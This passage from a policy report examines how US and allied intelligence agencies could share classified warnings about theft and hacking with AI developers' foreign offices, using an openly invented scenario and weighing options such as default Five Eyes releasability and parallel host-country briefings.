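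Section 4(e) mentions allies, but it concerns a different kind of intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The Secretary of State, in consultation with the Director, must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The section sets no deadline. A study of a Chinese laboratory's new model would clearly qualify, but a report that the invented group Slate Heron has recruited a contractor in London probably wouldn't, unless the group was stealing for a foreign AI developer.

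Sections 4(c) and 4(e) don't refer to each other. An agency could brief Anthropic under one and the British government under the other about the same hackers, and still have no new authority to brief Anthropic's staff in London.

The State Department could raise the subject in Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that officials describe as a way to unite the countries with the most advanced technology companies (The National, 2026). But the group's declared business is supply chains, energy, minerals and manufacturing, which have little to do with intelligence on hackers.

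### Could the termination clause cut a developer off?

Section 3(b) of the memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell says it expects the policies to become requirements in government contracts.

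Agencies may waive the clause for up to a year if they need the relationship for national security, and the memorandum gives threat intelligence sharing as one possible exception. The head of the agency must personally report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The clause could affect Anthropic, which, The National reported, had refused to remove protections on its technology despite government pressure. An official could describe that refusal as conduct the clause covers. But the memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, and no public document shows that an agency has used the clause against the company or granted it a waiver.

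Even if an agency used the clause, the warnings wouldn't necessarily stop, because the clause covers contracts and a partnership under section 4(c) could be a simple understanding with no money involved. The greater, indirect danger is to the company's facility clearance, which requires a sponsor. If the only sponsor is the agency that ends the contract, the company could lose its right to hold classified reports. A waiver could keep the contract in place while the company looks for another sponsor.

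It is also unclear whether the drafters had in mind sharing by companies, sharing with them, or both. AI developers see hackers misuse their models and can tell the government about it, so a waiver might exist mainly to keep that information coming in. An agency that grants one should state that it also covers warnings to the company. A waiver wouldn't lift any separate restriction on a company or affect NOFORN.

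Anthropic has nonetheless stayed in contact with the intelligence agencies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in confidential talks with the administration since the summer. They had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, about faster-than-expected progress on mathematics that could help break encryption.

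### What agencies have done since June

By early December, no agency seems to have announced a partnership under section 4(c). This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because both sides have reasons to keep one quiet, and the encryption talks stayed secret for months.

The NSA is supposed to work through its AI Security Center, which has been renamed. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page gives the center's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the military). That mission covers a developer that sells to the Pentagon, but less clearly covers a model sold only to the public. Section 4(c) seems to fill this gap by offering similar support to other companies.

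In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Such an agreement could give a company a sponsor for a US facility clearance, but it wouldn't make the company's London subsidiary eligible for one.

The encryption talks show how foreign offices could complicate even a trusted relationship. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, and that one of intelligence officials' fears was that China might steal it. If any of the researchers were in London, someone had to tell them to stop. It isn't public whether anyone abroad was involved or, if so, what reason they were given.

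*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order of 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and help distribute fixes.

That is useful for a multinational, because a repair can normally go to every office. In the invented case, the clearinghouse might help fix the flaw that the group used against its earlier victim. But it has no stated role in identifying attackers or warning their next target, so it is unlikely to mention Hale or the break-in at Narvik.

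**Model testing.** The same order created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models count as powerful enough, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", which Breaking Defense (2026) takes to mean that developers may or may not learn the results. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained in the same article that a company can't see or contest the test.

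The release rules could keep a company's own staff from reading assessments of their work. If the NSA tested a Google DeepMind model and gave Google a NOFORN assessment, the British researchers who built the model couldn't read it, even though they might be the best people to fix whatever the NSA had found.

The order doesn't mention foreign nationals, foreign subsidiaries or allied governments. The framework might, but it was still unpublished on 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In August the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

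**The White House accord.** On 29 September President Trump published a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the AI company now owned by SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

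- By 31 December 2026, each company forms a team to monitor model safety, hires an outside auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments requires the government to share anything, and none concerns staff or sites abroad. The outside auditors could add to the difficulty. If an auditor asks why a company suddenly restricted one employee's access, the reason may be a classified warning that the company can't discuss.

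Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's vice chairs is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Information would therefore flow mainly from the companies to the government.

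The President said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Allied governments weren't on that list. CISA has the most experience of passing unclassified warnings to companies, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described it as "nowhere to be seen" in the project in early October.

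| Scheme | Company sites abroad | Foreign staff | Allied agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum 11, published text | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only in section 4(e), on foreign AI |
| NSA's AI center, stated mission | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though the center has issued public advice with allies |
| Executive order of 2 June | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
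| Accord commitments with deadlines | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Clayton's position is still a reason for some hope. He can designate a developer's foreign security team as an eligible recipient of US intelligence, and he now also leads the task force that meets the developers, so they could ask him for the designation at one of its meetings.

### The British, Australian and Canadian channels

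While the US government works on its own partnerships, a developer's foreign offices can approach the agencies of their host countries. Three British bodies matter most, and Australia and Canada have rough equivalents.

| Country | Hackers | Spies, insiders and buildings | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ | National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5 | AI Security Institute |
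| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate | Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment | Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) | Canadian AI Safety Institute |

The NCSC's free Early Warning service avoids a main difficulty with technical indicators. A company registers its internet addresses and domains, and the NCSC tells it when threat data shows a possible attack on them. The agency searches its own data for the company's addresses, so it doesn't have to give the company a list of secret addresses to look up. The NCSC could tell the London engineer that a particular laptop seems to be infected without telling her how anyone knows.

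This works only for activity that shows up in the NCSC's data, and it wouldn't reveal that Hale had been recruited. The NPSA is the better channel for that. It advises organizations on insider risk, physical security and approaches by foreign states, and as part of MI5 it is close to the people who would investigate Hale. It could help the London office decide how to limit his access without alerting him.

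The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. Its staff test advanced models and know the developers' researchers well, so they could explain to an intelligence officer which machines hold model weights or why an unusual transfer matters. But the institute isn't an intelligence agency and can't approve the release of a GCHQ report, let alone an American one.

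A 2024 change to Canadian law lets CSIS share information with companies and other outsiders to help them resist threats to national security. Information shared under that power can't include personal details about Canadians or other people in Canada, except the recipient. CSIS could tell Google DeepMind's Montreal office how a foreign intelligence service recruits researchers, but it would need some other legal basis to name a researcher it suspects.

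The third-party rule still applies to any American intelligence that these agencies hold. The AI testing bodies form an international network, but its public work is on evaluating models, and the intelligence agencies would still have to pass a warning about thieves to each other. In Norway, the manager at Narvik would deal with the National Security Authority about hackers and the Police Security Service about intruders.

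No public document describes a standing arrangement for any of these agencies to pass classified warnings to a frontier developer. Some probably do so informally, since the London offices are large and the agencies are good at keeping such contacts quiet.

### Proposals for a US fusion center

Most published proposals deal with the earlier problem of getting US intelligence to developers at all. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion center where the government and the companies would combine what they know. She calls the June dispute over Anthropic's models a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they played. She also warns that knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous AI capabilities will remain highly classified.

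Hersman's main concern is misuse, especially for biological weapons, but the same center could handle theft. She also cites three research organizations that want something similar. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a federal fusion point for information on AI risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national security intelligence with developers, and the Center for a New American Security recommends more information-sharing with the industry.

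A center like this would help the American in San Francisco, but it would help the London engineer only if its officials had authority to release reports abroad. That requires changing the rules.

### Make AI threat reports releasable by default

Corbett and Danoy propose making finished US intelligence releasable to the Five Eyes by default. A narrower version, which is my own extension of their idea, could cover only reports on threats to AI developers. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) could tell analysts to mark such reports REL TO USA, FVEY, and require a senior official to approve any tighter marking. The Director would have to change DNI guidance on release markings and approve a standing arrangement for the topic, but Congress wouldn't have to act.

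British and Australian officials would then have the server addresses on the day of the report, and the FBI wouldn't have to spend seven working days asking. The default wouldn't be much use to a company unless it also gave those governments blanket permission to pass technical indicators on to developers.

If every report on AI theft goes to five governments by default, analysts might write less. An analyst protecting a source close to the hackers has good reason to leave out revealing details or to request an exemption each time, and after a year the exemption could be as routine as NOFORN is now. Default sharing should therefore start with indicators and the hackers' methods, where analysts usually have less to protect.

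### Set up a joint Five Eyes cell for developers

Another option is a small office with an officer from each of the five countries, which would brief each developer once on behalf of all five. I know of no one who has proposed exactly this. The nearest published idea is in the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which calls for circles of international cooperation on AI threats, with an inner group for "coalition defense" and another for countries that produce AI.

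Each government would have to consent in advance under the third-party rule, giving its officer in the cell authority to release certain kinds of intelligence to certain companies without seeking approval from the capital each time. If a warning combined Australian addresses with a British account of a break-in, two officers at neighboring desks could approve it in an afternoon. They could also agree on one text for the San Francisco and London offices, so that staff in both could discuss it.

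But a shared cell doesn't remove anyone's veto. If governments send officers without real authority, the cell becomes another place where warnings wait for five approvals, and the most cautious partner decides what everyone is told. The cell would also be an attractive target because it would hold intelligence from five countries about the same hackers. Norway and Switzerland would still need separate arrangements. The cell seems worth trying only after two or three governments have shown they can agree on simpler releases.

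### Let each host government brief its own offices

Parallel briefings need the fewest changes. On an agreed day, the FBI would brief headquarters, the NCSC or NPSA would brief the London office, and Norwegian officials would brief the manager at Narvik. This option, too, comes from analysis and has no known proposer. No general rule has to change, because an originator can already consent to a foreign government telling a named company. However, the usual request has to change to cover that consent from the beginning.

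This arrangement lets each government deal with people it can vet, in rooms it controls and under its own law. It also works outside the Five Eyes.

Here too, the offices might not be allowed to compare what they heard. Suppose the London office hears Hale's name and the San Francisco office hears that someone has copied the floor plan at Narvik. Neither knows enough to connect the two, and each may believe it has the whole story. The remedy is for every consent to list the people in the other offices with whom the listener may discuss the briefing. Originators might refuse, but at least they would be refusing a specific request about four or five people.

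Timing is harder to fix. If Norway takes a week longer than Britain to arrange its briefing, the agencies must either delay London or let it act first, which could alert the hackers. For an urgent threat to a building, the host country should probably go ahead alone.

### Give vetted allied staff direct access

The most direct remedy would be to let a US agency brief the British engineer herself once Britain had vetted her. Corbett and Danoy's proposal for Five Eyes personnel and the clearance provision in US arms export rules are partial models for this. Extending either to a private developer's employees is again an option raised by this report's analysis.

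Changing the ordinary contractor rules would take a long time, because the government would have to amend the regulation that keeps intelligence out of limited access authorizations, or write a separate one. It would also have to agree with Britain on who sponsors and vets the employees.

The Director's power to designate foreign recipients could be a quicker way to start a trial. He might designate six vetted people at one developer's London office and let originators release indicators and methods to them, with Britain providing the room. The British engineer could then work on the same warning as her American colleague, but the arrangement would not help the Indian engineer in Zürich.

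The main objection to wider access concerns what happens after a leak. The United States can prosecute an American who gives a report to the hackers, but prosecuting a British employee in London would depend on British prosecutors or extradition. Before the first briefing, Britain would have to confirm that its secrets laws covered her. The FBI's arrest of a foreign engineer at OpenAI in October also makes this a difficult time to ask for wider access, even though the engineer was not a vetted employee chosen by an allied government.

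A trial limited to Secret indicators would keep the possible damage small, because the agency would lose little if the hackers learned that it knew one server's address. The trial should exclude the intercepted message about Hale, regardless of the reader's citizenship.
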